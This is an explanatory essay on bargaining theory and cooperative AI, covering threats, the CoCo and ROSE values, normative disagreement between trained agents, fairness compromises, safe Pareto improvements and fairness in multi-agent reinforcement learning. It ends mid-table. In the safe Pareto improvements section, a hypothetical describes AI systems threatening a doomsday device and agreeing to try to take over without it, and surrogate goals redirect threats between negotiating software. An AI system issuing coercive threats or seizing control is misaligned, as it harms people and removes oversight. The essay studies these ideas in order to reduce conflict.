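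But a biased coin works just as well. By varying the bias, the players can reach any point on the frontier from (12, 0) to (0, 6), and all of these points are correlated equilibria. Choosing a fair coin because it seems natural is already a judgement about fairness, and the equilibrium was supposed to come before any such judgement. Diffractor admits having no principled way to choose.

One reader of the post suggested that the players could bargain over the fallback too. That bargain would need its own fallback, and so on, although there might be less to argue about each time. Another reader proposed using whatever actually happens when talks break down. This is sensible if the radios have been colliding for years, because everyone knows what will continue without a deal. It is harder to apply when the players have always reached an agreement, because nobody has seen what happens without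 one.

### Threats that pay

Suppose player 2 in the original radio game buys a jammer. If player 2 jams while player 1 transmits, the payoffs are (0, 2.9). Player 2 would get slightly more by transmitting normally, so the equilibrium is still (1, 3). But if player 2 can commit to jamming whenever the talks fail, the disagreement point becomes (0, 2.9).

| Rule | Starting from (1, 3) | Starting from (0, 2.9) |
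|---|---|---|
| Same proportions as the starting point | (1.71, 5.14) | (0, 6) |
| Equal gains | (2.67, 4.67) | (2.07, 4.97) |
| Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky | (3.5, 4.25) | (3.1, 4.45) |

Under every rule in the table, player 2 benefits from a threat it would regret carrying out. With the Nash solution, player 2 gains 0.2 and player 1 loses 0.4. The proportional rule is the most vulnerable, because a player whose starting payoff is zero gets nothing from the agreement. The threat doesn't affect maximising the sum or max-min fairness, because neither uses a starting point.

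Nash included threats in his 1953 theory of bargaining. Each player first chooses a threat, a strategy they commit to using if the talks fail. The two threats determine the disagreement point, and the players then get the Nash bargaining solution measured from that point. Both players know this in advance, so they choose threats for their effect on the final bargain.

In the radio game, a disagreement point of (d1, d2) leads to a final payoff for player 1 of

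6 + d1/2 − d2.

Player 1 wants a threat that makes this as large as possible, and player 2 wants one that makes it as small as possible, because player 2 gains when player 1 loses on the frontier. Without the jammer, both do best by threatening to transmit, so the threats lead to the equilibrium. With the jammer, player 2 threatens to jam, because it gains from any threat that would hurt player 1 more than twice as much as it would hurt player 2.

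Bargaining from threats can leave a player worse off than at the equilibrium. Treutlein shows this with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives (4, 4) and the equilibrium gives (3, 3). One player also has a punishing action that can reduce the other's payoff to −3 and leave the punisher with 2. With that threat as the starting point, the Nash solution gives the punisher 4.75 and the other player 2.5, which is less than the 3 that player would get if both played the equilibrium.

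Treutlein raises two doubts about such solutions. First, these solutions assume that people can commit to actions they won't want to take, which is often false. If player 1 rejects the jamming threat, player 2 gets 2.9 by jamming and 3 by not jamming, so without a binding commitment it won't jam. Second, they reward coercion, and a rational player may do better by refusing to give in.

Diffractor takes these as reasons to start from an equilibrium. Each player's fallback if the talks fail is then a best response to the other's, so neither has chosen a fallback just to frighten the other. On this view, the jammer shows why players should not be allowed to choose the starting point strategically, and the bargain should still start from (1, 3).

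That protection is incomplete because, as a reader pointed out, it gives players a reason to change their preferences before bargaining begins. If player 2 came to enjoy jamming enough to value the outcome at 3.1 instead of 2.9, jamming would become part of the equilibrium, and a rule that ignores empty threats could then reward player 2 for becoming spiteful.

### The CoCo value

Side payments make the role of threats easier to see. If the radio game's payoffs are in dollars, Kalai and Kalai's "cooperative-competitive" (CoCo) value is (5, 7). Threats affect this value through the competitive part of its formula, where hurting the other player counts as much as helping oneself.

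With the jammer, the competitive part ends at (0, 2.9), where half the difference between the players' payoffs is −1.45 instead of −1. The CoCo value moves from (5, 7) to (4.55, 7.45), so player 2 earns an extra 45 cents without switching the jammer on. In a more dramatic example from Diffractor, if you gain the ability to do something that costs you nothing and that I would pay $1,000 to prevent, the CoCo value gives you another $500 for not doing it.

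The CoCo value is hard to dismiss as an oddity. Kalai and Kalai show that it agrees with the threat-based solutions of Nash, Harsanyi, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten when players can make side payments. In *Cooperative strategic games*, Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) extend this kind of solution to any number of players and prove that only one rule satisfies their short list of axioms.

Diffractor rejects an axiom shared by the CoCo value and Nash's 1953 theory, that having more options never leaves a player worse off. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver whose car has no steering wheel can't swerve, so a sensible opponent will. Giving that driver a steering wheel leaves them worse off, because the opponent can then demand that they take turns swerving.

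The same example shows why the axiom makes threats profitable. I might give a lot of money to someone who could do nothing except hurt me, because nothing else would help. The axiom implies that I must give at least as much to someone who could hurt me but also has other options, and Diffractor sees no reason to accept that.

### The ROSE value

The ROSE (Random-Order Surplus Extraction) value, a later proposal by the same writer, is designed to make threats less profitable. It is based on a procedure in which one player commits to a strategy first and then pays the other just enough to cooperate. Each player is equally likely to take either role, and a player's ROSE value is their average payoff across the two roles.

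For two players who can make side payments, let *M* be the largest possible total. For each strategy player 1 might commit to, including random ones, we calculate

(largest total that player 2's reply could produce) − (most that player 2 could get for itself).

Let X1 be the largest value of this difference over all of player 1's strategies, and define X2 in the same way with the players swapped. The ROSE value is then

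M/2 + (X1 − X2)/2 for player 1, and M/2 + (X2 − X1)/2 for player 2.

In the radio game, *M* is 12. If player 1 commits to transmitting, player 2 can get 3 by transmitting too, so player 1 pays it 3 to stay quiet and keeps 9. If player 2 commits to transmitting, player 1 can get 1 by itself, so player 2 pays it 1 to stay quiet and keeps 5 of the total of 6. No other strategies do better, so X1 = 9, X2 = 5 and the ROSE value is (8, 4). Both players do better than at the equilibrium, but player 1 now gets most of the gain.

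Comparing the jammer with a device that lets player 2 destroy $1 of player 1's money, whatever player 1 does, shows what sort of threat this resists. In this example, using either one costs player 2 ten cents, and jamming doesn't harm player 1 when player 1 is quiet.

| Threat available to player 2 | CoCo value | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 7) | (8, 4) |
| Destroy $1 whatever player 1 does | (4.55, 7.45) | (8, 4) |
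| Jam player 1's signal | (4.55, 7.45) | (7.55, 4.45) |

Destroying money doesn't help player 2 under the ROSE value. It lowers what player 1 could get alone by $1, but it also lowers the total by at least as much, so there is no extra surplus to extract. Jamming does help, because it hurts player 1 only when player 1 transmits. Player 2 no longer has to pay player 1 to stay quiet, and it gains 45 cents, the same as under the CoCo value.

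The ROSE value's author admits that conditional threats like this still benefit the player who makes them. Their effect depends on how much the threatener can gain from them, not on how much harm they would do, so devising worse punishments eventually stops helping. But this limit does not protect player 1 in the running example. Without side payments, the corresponding version of the ROSE value gives (3.5, 4.25), and the jammer moves it to (3.1, 4.45), just as it does with the Nash solution.

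The theory also has gaps. Its author has proved it from simple axioms only for the case where one player can only pay the other, and has not proved that a ROSE outcome always exists when players can't make side payments. Some bargaining problems have several ROSE outcomes, so the problem of choosing among equilibria returns.

Readers have questioned whether the results are fair. One imagined a baker who has already made a loaf and can either give it to a customer or throw it away. The baker gets nothing from either option, so under the ROSE value the customer needs to pay only a token amount, say one cent, however much they want the bread. The baker could avoid this by agreeing a price before baking, but then the outcome depends on when the bargaining starts.

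Another reader asked whether we should want to resist every conditional threat. Suppose you could steal my gold, and I could defend my house so that the theft would leave you worse off. My defence is a conditional threat, but few people would call it extortion. A payoff table doesn't record that the gold is mine. Treutlein similarly argues that telling extortion from fair trade requires a prior view of the default outcome. If so, we can't find a fair starting point just by removing the threats, because we need a view about the starting point to decide what counts as a threat.

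## What happens when players disagree about what is fair?

Suppose both players in the radio game accept (1, 3) as the starting point, but player 1 thinks the Nash bargaining solution is fair and player 2 thinks they should gain equally. Player 1 insists on a payoff of 3.5 and player 2 on 4.67. The channel can't deliver both, because 3.5 + 2·4.67 is more than 12. If neither gives way, they go back to interfering with each other and get (1, 3).

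Both players lose more by disagreeing than the amount they disagree about. The two proposals differ by 0.83 for player 1 and 0.42 for player 2. Compared with accepting the other's proposal, player 1 loses 1.67 by holding out and player 2 loses 1.25. Baumann warns that cooperation can fail like this even when everyone knows all the payoffs, for instance if one side favours the Nash solution and the other the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

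Players can all want a mutually beneficial outcome but have different principles for choosing one. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) calls this problem normative disagreement.

### One game with three fair outcomes

Their simplest example is an uneven version of the battle of the sexes. Each player chooses B or S, and they get something only if they match:

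| | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both ways of matching are equilibria, and both are on the Pareto frontier. Maximising the sum leads to (4, 1), which totals 5, while max-min fairness leads to (2, 2), which totals 4. The product of the payoffs is 4 in both cases. If the players choose between the two outcomes by tossing a coin that both can see, they get (3, 1.5) on average, which has a product of 4.5, the highest possible.

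If player 1 wants the largest total and player 2 wants to protect the worst-off player, player 1 will choose B and player 2 will choose S. Both then get nothing, although neither is selfish by their own standards.

This disagreement doesn't arise in some coordination games. If the agreements were worth (3, 2) and (2, 3), a coin toss would give each player 2.5 on average, and no welfare function that treats the players alike would rank anything above it. Such functions can also rule out an agreement that one player prefers. In a game with agreements worth (15, 10) and (1, 11), player 2 prefers the second, but it has a lower total and a lower minimum, so player 2 can't defend it on impartial grounds. Stastny and colleagues therefore concentrate on asymmetric games like the one in the table, where each player can defend their preferred agreement with a reasonable principle.

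### Agents that trained apart

They worried that two companies might each train a system to negotiate for them and deploy it without first agreeing on a rule. To imitate this, they compared agents that had trained together (self-play) with agents that had trained separately and were then paired (cross-play).

They used four environments. The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game each have a single obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, two agents move around a grid, gaining 1 for each coin they pick up and losing 2 whenever the other agent takes a coin of their colour. In the other two environments, players can disagree about how to cooperate. One is the B-or-S game above, played repeatedly. The other is a new coin game in which two coins appear at a time. The agents can collect the "cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, and it benefits one of them more. Only the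 agent of the matching colour can collect the "disagreement coin". Always taking the cooperation coin gives the largest total payoff, but a rule that penalises inequality lets the agent who benefits less sometimes take a disagreement coin.

The agents learned by one of two methods:

- Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) adjusts an agent's strategy while allowing for the effect on what the other agent learns. It has no explicit welfare function.
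- Approximate Markov tit-for-tat learns one strategy that maximises a chosen welfare function and another that punishes. It switches to punishment when the other agent seems to be cheating. The welfare function was either the sum of the payoffs or the sum minus a penalty for inequality.

To avoid favouring one view of fairness, Stastny and colleagues scored each result under every welfare function used in that environment and kept the highest score. A score of 0 means cooperation failed, and 1 means the outcome was the best possible under at least one function.

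In the prisoner's dilemma and the original Coin Game, agents trained apart usually cooperated. In the other two environments, agents trained apart did slightly worse than agents trained together if they had the same welfare function, and much worse if they had different ones. In the repeated B-or-S game, LOLA agents from different training pairs could not coordinate, even though they had not been given a principle to disagree about. Some pairs had settled on (4, 1) during training and others on (2, 2).

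The researchers then tried agents that could change their rule, which they call norm-adaptive. Such an agent has a set of acceptable welfare functions and starts with one of them. If the other agent seems to be following a different acceptable function, it picks again from its set. It punishes only behaviour that it can't explain in this way. In the new coin game, the tit-for-tat agents had these average scores:

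| First agent's rule | Second agent: sum | Second agent: less inequality | Second agent: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Less inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the agents followed different rules, the score was either 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which agent had which rule. This is probably because people and agents clash only when each asks for more than the other will give. If the agent who benefits more from the cooperation coin wants equality and the other wants the largest total, each offers more than the other demands. Where the rules clashed, making only the second agent flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69, and making only the first flexible raised it to 0.91.

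These results come from small neural networks playing simple games in which every agent knew the other's payoffs. In the B-or-S game, agents that were supposed to maximise the sum sometimes learned to choose (2, 2), and the researchers discarded them, which affects how we should read the results. In the new coin game, LOLA agents mostly learned fairly equal outcomes, so the ones labelled "utilitarian" were only slightly closer to the largest total. That comparison is therefore weak evidence about what happens when players disagree.

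### Later tests

Later experiments with language models suggest that training players separately is not enough to cause failure. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) tested pairs of models in negotiations. When their goals conflicted strongly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini together achieved 79.8% of the best joint result, compared with 63.7% and 68.2% respectively when each negotiated with a copy of itself. This advantage, the reverse of the 2021 pattern, shrank as the goals became more compatible. The models had not been trained to follow opposing welfare functions, so the experiment doesn't contradict the finding that such conflicts are harmful.

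Talking doesn't always resolve a conflict either. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that GPT-4o, now an old model, coordinated less well in a version of the battle of the sexes with communication than without it.

In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), language models told to be either fair or aggressive bargained over road space. They reached agreement in 750 of 1,080 trials (69.4%), and settings with a fairness instruction generally did better than those in which both agents were aggressive. But agents did not all interpret "fair" the same way. *Sharing the Road* (2026) found that when only one side was told to be fair, the effect depended on which group of vehicles it represented. An agent could take fairness to mean allowing for different safety needs, which need not involve giving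 up any road. Two agents given the same instruction to be fair could therefore still make incompatible demands.

### The cost of being flexible

Even if flexible agents do better, it doesn't follow that everyone should be flexible, because other players can exploit them. Suppose each player in the B-or-S game decides in advance whether to insist on their favourite agreement or accept either one. Two flexible players are equally likely to settle on each agreement, and we can ignore the few rounds they spend searching.

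| | Player 2 insists on (2, 2) | Player 2 accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 insists on (4, 1)** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1 accepts either** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

When players disagree about what is fair, choosing whether to insist on their own view or be flexible is a game of Chicken. Each player does best to insist if the other is flexible, and to be flexible if the other insists. The players therefore disagree about who should be flexible instead of about the outcome.

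Stastny and colleagues show that this is a general difficulty. Suppose each player follows the strategy from their own favourite equilibrium. Player 2 then acts as it would at (2, 2), and because that is an equilibrium, player 1 can't do better than play its own part in it and get 2. By the same argument, player 2 can't get more than 1, so two such players can get at most (2, 1). A strategy that does better against players with other principles can no longer be part of an equilibrium, so someone could profit by exploiting it.

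Two players who punish what they see as cheating can do far worse than (2, 1). Each may see the other's honest attempt at fairness as cheating and retaliate, and both may keep retaliating indefinitely.

### Accepting an unfair bargain at a price

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that you may accept a bargain you consider unfair to yourself only if the other player also does worse than they would under the outcome you consider fair.

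The example is a prisoner's dilemma played for four rounds. In each round, mutual cooperation gives (3, 3), mutual defection gives (2, 2), and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. The players can read each other's source code, so they can make binding agreements. Mutual defection in every round is the equilibrium and gives a total of (8, 8), while mutual cooperation in every round gives (12, 12).

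Suppose the other player will cooperate in only three rounds, and only if you cooperate in all four. You would get 9 and they would get 14. That is better for you than 8 and is on the Pareto frontier. Yudkowsky argues that you should still refuse, because if others can see that you would accept, nobody will offer you anything better.

The harder case is a player who honestly thinks that (12, 12) favours you too much and that (11, 13) would be fair. (With these payoffs, the other player can get at most 12⅔ if you get 11, but the rounding doesn't affect the argument.) Accepting (11, 13) rewards people for having self-serving ideas of fairness, but if you both refuse to compromise, you end up with (8, 8).

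Yudkowsky's rule allows a compromise such as (10, 11). From your point of view, you get 2 less than is fair, but the other player gets 11 instead of the 12 they would have got by agreeing with you. From their point of view, they get 2 less than is fair, and you get 10 instead of 11. Neither of you has a reason to exaggerate, and you both do better than at the equilibrium.

To carry this out, each player prepares a list of acceptable outcomes. It begins with the outcome they think is fair, and each later entry is worse for both players, as in (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). The players settle on a point that both lists allow. If there is no such point, they fall back on the equilibrium. Yudkowsky adds that players shouldn't tailor their lists to a particular opponent in a way that rewards them for skewed claims. Players also need to consider an opponent's other options, because selling someone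 half as many goods at an unfairly low price is no penalty if they can buy the other half next door on the same terms.

The rule takes each player's view of fairness as given and doesn't define a fair outcome itself. It also works without a common unit, because it depends only on whether each player does better or worse under one outcome than under another.

### Why not meet halfway on the frontier?

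The compromise (10, 11) has a total of 21, compared with 24 for (12, 12), so it wastes 3 of the 8 units the players could have gained by cooperating. Splitting the difference seems more sensible. In the radio game, the point halfway between the Nash solution and equal gains is about (3.08, 4.46), which is on the frontier and so wastes nothing.

But splitting the difference rewards exaggeration. If player 2 claimed that (1, 5.5) was fair, the halfway point would move to (2.25, 4.88). Any other fixed compromise on the frontier between the two claims has the same defect, because it gives player 2 more than player 1 thinks is fair. Player 2 therefore does better by disagreeing than by agreeing. To remove that incentive, the players have to settle below the frontier.

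Stuart Armstrong, replying to Yudkowsky, suggested that each player get what the *other* player thinks is fair for them, so that as little as possible is lost. In the prisoner's dilemma, you get 11 and the other player gets 12, for a total of 23, which is better for both of you than (10, 11). In the radio game, player 1 gets the 2.67 that player 2 considers fair, and player 2 gets the 4.25 that player 1 considers fair. The total is 6.92, and about one slot in fourteen stays empty.

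On a graph of the payoffs, both rules use the rectangle whose opposite corners are the equilibrium, (1, 3), and Armstrong's point, (2.67, 4.25). Everywhere inside it, each player gets less than the other player thinks is fair for them. Armstrong's rule gives the top corner, while Yudkowsky's gives a point inside the rectangle.

The main objection to Armstrong's version is that it has no penalty for overclaiming. Your claim about fairness affects only the other player's payoff, so you lose nothing by making an extreme one. If player 2 declares that (1, 5.5) is fair, the result is (1, 4.25). Player 1 gains nothing from the agreement, and player 2 still gets its full 4.25. One reader of the proposal called agents who would do this "pirates", meaning that they choose the worst outcome for others whenever their own payoff is the same. Another pointed out that players could also use their claims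 as threats, since carrying out a threat wouldn't lower their own payoff.

Under Yudkowsky's rule, even a small penalty lowers the payoff from piracy. Suppose player 1 takes 0.1 units from player 2 for every unit player 1 has to concede. If player 2 will allow player 1 only 1 unit instead of 3.5, player 2 gets 4 rather than 4.25.

### How large should the penalty be?

The cost of a penalty is that it also falls on people who are sincere. We can work out the trade-off in the radio game. Let *r* be the amount each player takes from the other for every unit they concede. Player 1, who favours the Nash solution, accepts outcomes up to

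u2 = 4.25 − r(3.5 − u1),

and player 2, who favours equal gains, accepts outcomes up to

u1 = 2.67 − r(4.67 − u2).

They settle where the two lines cross. With *r* = 0, this is Armstrong's point.

A dishonest player 2 might agree with player 1 about what is fair but pretend to believe in equal gains. Some opponents give in completely, and player 2 then gains 0.42. The others apply the rule. The last column of the table gives the share of opponents who must give in before pretending benefits player 2.

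| Penalty *r* | Payoffs | Total | Pretending pays if more than this share give in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2.67, 4.25) | 6.92 | 0% |
| 0.1 | (2.62, 4.16) | 6.78 | 18% |
| 0.5 | (2.11, 3.56) | 5.67 | 63% |

If the players had agreed on either rule, the total would have been between 7.33 and 7.75. With no penalty, a single pushover in the population is enough to make lying worthwhile. A penalty of 0.1 deters lying unless pushovers are fairly common, and it reduces sincere players' payoffs only slightly. A penalty of 0.5 deters lying much more strongly, but it eliminates almost half of what the players gain at Armstrong's point.

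Yudkowsky made the same point in general terms, that the penalty must be steep enough that a few exploitable agents don't tempt everyone else to change their claims. Several readers argued for making it as small as possible. If both players are known to be unexploitable, each does better with a gentler penalty, and as the penalty shrinks towards zero they approach Armstrong's outcome. One reader described punishment for unfairness as "training wheels" for agents that can't yet trust each other. That seems right, but the players who most need such a rule usually don't know whether the other side is sincere.

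The discussion did not resolve how to handle games with more than two players, where an agreement might give one player more than their fair share at the expense of a third.

### Making failure less costly

Another approach reduces the damage from incompatible demands without resolving them. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, whose representatives negotiate over territory. Even brilliant negotiators may fail to settle on the same equilibrium, which could lead to war. The countries could instead agree in advance that if talks fail, a lottery will award the territory, giving each country the same chance of getting it as it would have of winning the war. Both would avoid the damage of fighting, and nobody would have to say what a fair division would be.

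This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how the players bargain that leaves nobody worse off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in April 2026 by the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni argues for using such changes to prevent conflict between advanced AI systems. DiGiovanni is concerned that AI systems may be able to make binding commitments faster than they can check each other's. Two systems might each lock in a demand for 60% of some resource before either learns what the other has done.

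A player who promises to back down if the demands clash gives an opponent who can see that promise a reason to demand more. Each side may therefore make its demand unconditional. This is again the problem of flexible players being exploited.

DiGiovanni proposes making conflict less harmful while the players continue to bargain as if it were just as harmful as before. In the radio game with the jammer, failed talks lead to (0, 2.9). The players could agree that if talks fail, they will both transmit normally and get (1, 3), but still make the demands they would have made with jamming as the fallback. Player 2 would then keep whatever advantage the jammer gives it in bargaining. If their demands turned out to be incompatible, both players would be better off than if player 2 had used the jammer.

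A second method is a surrogate goal. Player 1 could set up its negotiating software to give in as readily to a threat to delete a worthless file as to a threat of jamming. Jamming slightly lowers player 2's own payoff, so if deleting the file does not, player 2 will threaten to delete the file instead. Player 2 can extract the same concessions as before, but if it carries out the threat, no useful data is lost. The method works only if player 2 believes that player 1 will treat the two threats alike.

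Neither method makes the bargain fairer. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, one AI system demands half the influence over a successor's values, and another demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. The improvement is to agree that if talks fail, each will try to take over without the device, but the second system still demands 80%. Preserving bargaining power makes the change easier for both sides to accept, but it also leaves an unjust advantage in place.

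### What the players can guarantee without agreeing

There are usually many safe improvements, and some favour one player more than others. The players could therefore disagree about which to use, just as they disagreed about the original bargain. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution for players who act through computer programs that can read each other's code.

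In their example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. Slot 1 is worth (3, 1), slot 2 is worth (1, 3) and slot 3 is worth (1, 1). If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and the payoffs are (0, 0). Each might insist on its own favourite because it expects the other to yield. Their programs could avoid this failure as follows:

1. Each program has a default strategy. If the defaults lead to an efficient outcome, the programs follow them.
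2. If not, each program announces a set of better outcomes that it would accept. What it announces can depend on the other's program.
3. If the sets overlap, the programs choose an efficient outcome from the overlap. If they don't, the programs follow their defaults.

Announcing a set of acceptable outcomes lets player 1 prepare for different opponents. Suppose player 1 will accept any outcome that gives player 2 at most 1. If player 2 is accommodating, they can still agree on (3, 1). If player 2 likewise allows player 1 at most 1, the best outcome that both sets contain is (1, 1), which is still better than not meeting.

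DiGiovanni and colleagues call the point (1, 1) the Pareto meet minimum. It gives each player the lowest payoff they get at any efficient outcome. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, each player loses nothing by being willing to fall back at least that far. The fallback matters only when bargaining would have failed, and it never gives the other player more than they could have had by conceding completely, so it gives the other player no reason to bargain harder.

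Macé and colleagues (2024), in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, connect this result to the proposals of Yudkowsky and Armstrong. With two players, Armstrong's rule produces the Pareto meet minimum if each claims that their own favourite efficient outcome is the fair one. In the B-or-S game this minimum is (2, 1), the same limit that Stastny and colleagues found for players who each follow their own principle. The new result adds an argument that each player would choose to take part, which Yudkowsky did not prove.

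Strengthening the guarantee requires further assumptions. If player 1 is almost sure that player 2 will give way in the renegotiation, player 1 does best by holding out there too. The players may therefore end up with payoffs of (1, 1), even though tossing a coin between the first two slots would give each of them 2 on average.

The guarantee is more useful when failure would be worse. If two nations can divide territory worth 100 or fight a war that leaves each of them at −50, the guarantee raises each nation's worst case from −50 to 0. In the radio game, it adds nothing. Each player's lowest efficient payoff is 0, or 1 and 3 respectively if we count only outcomes that leave neither player worse off than at the equilibrium. The players already get 1 and 3 by interfering with each other. Yudkowsky's rule can give them more, but only if their ideas of fairness are reasonably close.

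The proof also assumes that the players commit independently, know all the payoffs, can read each other's programs exactly, and don't expect to be punished for offering a fallback. DiGiovanni accepts that these assumptions need more work, and that the published program offers its fallback too freely, which leaves an opponent little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. Making the offer conditional on the opponent's behaviour appears to fix this, but nobody has yet confirmed it formally.

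The scheme also creates moral hazard, as insurance does, because players who know that conflict will be less harmful may demand more. DiGiovanni considers two safeguards. One requires a player to make the same demands whether or not the other player joins the scheme. The other requires the demands to be the same as if the player had known from the start that the other would not join. A player who always demands 60%, but would have demanded only 50% without the prospect of a less harmful conflict, passes the first test but fails the second. Researchers working on the agenda disagree about whether the second test is necessary.

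## What learning agents and language models do

No fair outcome can have a larger total payoff than the outcome that maximises the total. But agents that learn by trial and error may never find that outcome, so training them for a fairer goal could produce a larger total than training them to maximise it. This has happened in at least one experiment, while in others fairness reduced the total.

### Someone has to clean the river

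CleanUp is a standard test for reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error to earn rewards. Several agents move around a grid with apple trees and a river. An agent earns a reward only when it harvests an apple. Pollution builds up in the river, which slows the growth of apples and eventually stops it. An agent can clean the river, but not while it is harvesting, so it gives up its own rewards to do work that benefits everyone.

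If we train every agent to maximise the total number of apples, the best plan may well be for some agents to clean while others harvest. The total doesn't depend on who eats the apples, so the objective allows the cleaners to get none.

In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) compared this objective with proportional fairness, which maximises the sum of the logarithms of the agents' expected returns. They trained seven agents in episodes of 100 steps. Each agent had its own neural networks and saw only the area around it.

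| Training objective | Apples per episode | Agents that learned to harvest | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | about 40 | 2 of 7 | near 0.8 |
| Proportional fairness | about 120 | 7 of 7 | 0.2 or less |

The Gini coefficient is the average difference between two agents' harvests, divided by twice the average harvest. It is 0 when everyone gets the same amount. With seven agents, it would be 0.71 if two of them split all the apples equally and 0.86 if one took everything.

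Proportional fairness tripled the total, but this doesn't contradict the theory, because the agents trained on the total were far from maximising it. The fair agents harvested 120 apples, so the largest possible total is at least 120, and the agents trained on the total reached at most a third of it. The fair agents averaged about 17 apples each. In the other group, the two harvesters did slightly better, averaging about 20, while the other five did far worse.

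### How training for the total gets stuck

Xu and colleagues blame the shared reward. When every agent receives the group's total payoff, an idle agent earns as much as the two that are harvesting. Its reward rises and falls with what they do, so it learns little about which of its own actions helped, and it can settle into cleaning or doing nothing.

Proportional fairness changes how much each agent's success counts in training. The training method scores a joint action by its advantage, which is how much better an agent does after that action than it does on average. If Aj is agent *j*'s advantage and Vj is its expected return from the start of the episode, the two objectives score an action as

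A1 + … + An for the total, and A1/V1 + … + An/Vn for proportional fairness.

If one agent expects 20 apples and another expects 1, an extra apple counts 20 times as much for the second. Training therefore strongly reinforces whatever an agent that rarely harvests did when it came across an apple. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not separate it from other possible causes.

Agents can also get stuck because each of them learns separately. We can see this in the radio game by paying both players the total:

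| | Player 2 transmits | Player 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 transmits** | 4 | 12 |
| **Player 1 waits** | 6 | 0 |

Suppose that early in training player 1 waits and player 2 transmits, for a total payoff of 6. The total falls to 4 if player 1 also transmits, and to 0 if player 2 also waits. Neither can improve the total alone, so they may never reach the maximum of 12, which they would get if both switched. Two players who learned to split the slots equally would get a total of 9.

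### Training the comparison agents better

If poor training explains the CleanUp result, the advantage of fairness should shrink when the agents that maximise the total learn more effectively. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their method updates the agents one at a time, in a random order, and each update takes account of the changes already made to the others. They prove that, if the calculations are exact, no round of updates makes the shared objective worse, and the agents approach a Nash equilibrium of the game in which everyone's payoff is that objective. This doesn't guarantee the best outcome, because the outcome with a total of 6 in the table above is also such an equilibrium.

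The method works with any α-fair welfare function, and the researchers tried α = 0.5, 1 and 1.5. They compared these fair agents with agents given the same type of training to maximise total payoff. In CleanUp, the fair agents shared the apples more equally, but their advantage in total payoff was "minimal". The earlier proportional-fairness method seemed to do better than the new fair methods.

The researchers also used Harvest, a game in which apples grow back only if the agents leave enough unpicked. The fair agents seemed to collect slightly more apples than those trained to maximise the total payoff, and they again shared them more equally.

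The threefold advantage in CleanUp therefore almost disappeared against better-trained baselines. The new experiment also used episodes of 500 steps instead of 100, which may have contributed to the change. Still, the original result looks more like evidence about one training method than about fairness in general.

A higher α usually led to a more equal outcome, but training became unstable above 1. With α = 1.5, if one agent's expected return is ten times another's, an apple for the first counts only about 1/32 as much as an apple for the second. Training then depends almost entirely on the agents that are learning worst. If they stop exploring, the other agents get little useful feedback either. Raising α to approach max-min fairness can therefore make the outcome much harder to learn.

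### Caring about others, up to a point

In the first of the two papers, Xu and colleagues also varied how much each agent's objective depended on the others' returns. With an altruism level of *a*, agent *i* maximises

log Vi + *a* × (the sum of log Vj over all other agents).

An agent with *a* = 0 is selfish, and with *a* = 1 every agent has the same objective. In CleanUp, the agents collected the most apples at *a* = 0.7. The total and equality were both lowest at *a* = 1, although training on proportional fairness still beat training on the total. The harvest also fell at *a* = 0.2, because the agents had less reason to coordinate their cleaning. A little selfishness may help because it ties each agent's reward more closely to its own actions.

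For simple games, we can calculate how much altruism cooperation needs. In a prisoner's dilemma, let *R* be the payoff from mutual cooperation, *T* the payoff from cheating a cooperator, and *S* the payoff of the player who gets cheated. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if (1 + *a*) log *R* is at least log *T* + *a* log *S*, which means that

*a* ≥ (log *T* − log *R*)/(log *R* − log *S*).

With *T* = 4, *R* = 3 and *S* = 1, the threshold is about 0.26. If the players added plain payoffs instead of logarithms, it would be (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*), or 0.5. Logarithms measure proportional changes, and cheating raises the cheater's payoff by a third but cuts the victim's by two thirds. Logarithms give the lower threshold whenever payoffs are positive and *T* > *R* > *S*, so players who value proportional gains need less altruism to cooperate.

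### A hospital where fairness had a cost

La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, found that fairness made their agents less efficient. Their concern was fairness between groups, such as people with and without a mobility impairment. They began with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training method, and subtracted a penalty of

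*a* × (gap between the groups' past rewards) + *b* × (gap between their predicted rewards).

They called the result Fair-PPO and tried 25 combinations of *a* and *b*, including zero for both, which is ordinary PPO.

One of their tests simulated a hospital that admits 300 patients a day. Three learning agents send patients to wards, assign escorts to those who need help moving, and move doctors to busy wards. The table also includes SOTO, an earlier method that balances an agent's own reward against an α-fair welfare function.

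| Method | Patients treated per day | Gap in rewards between groups | Wait for an escort, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 105.9 | 6.83 | 3.94 |
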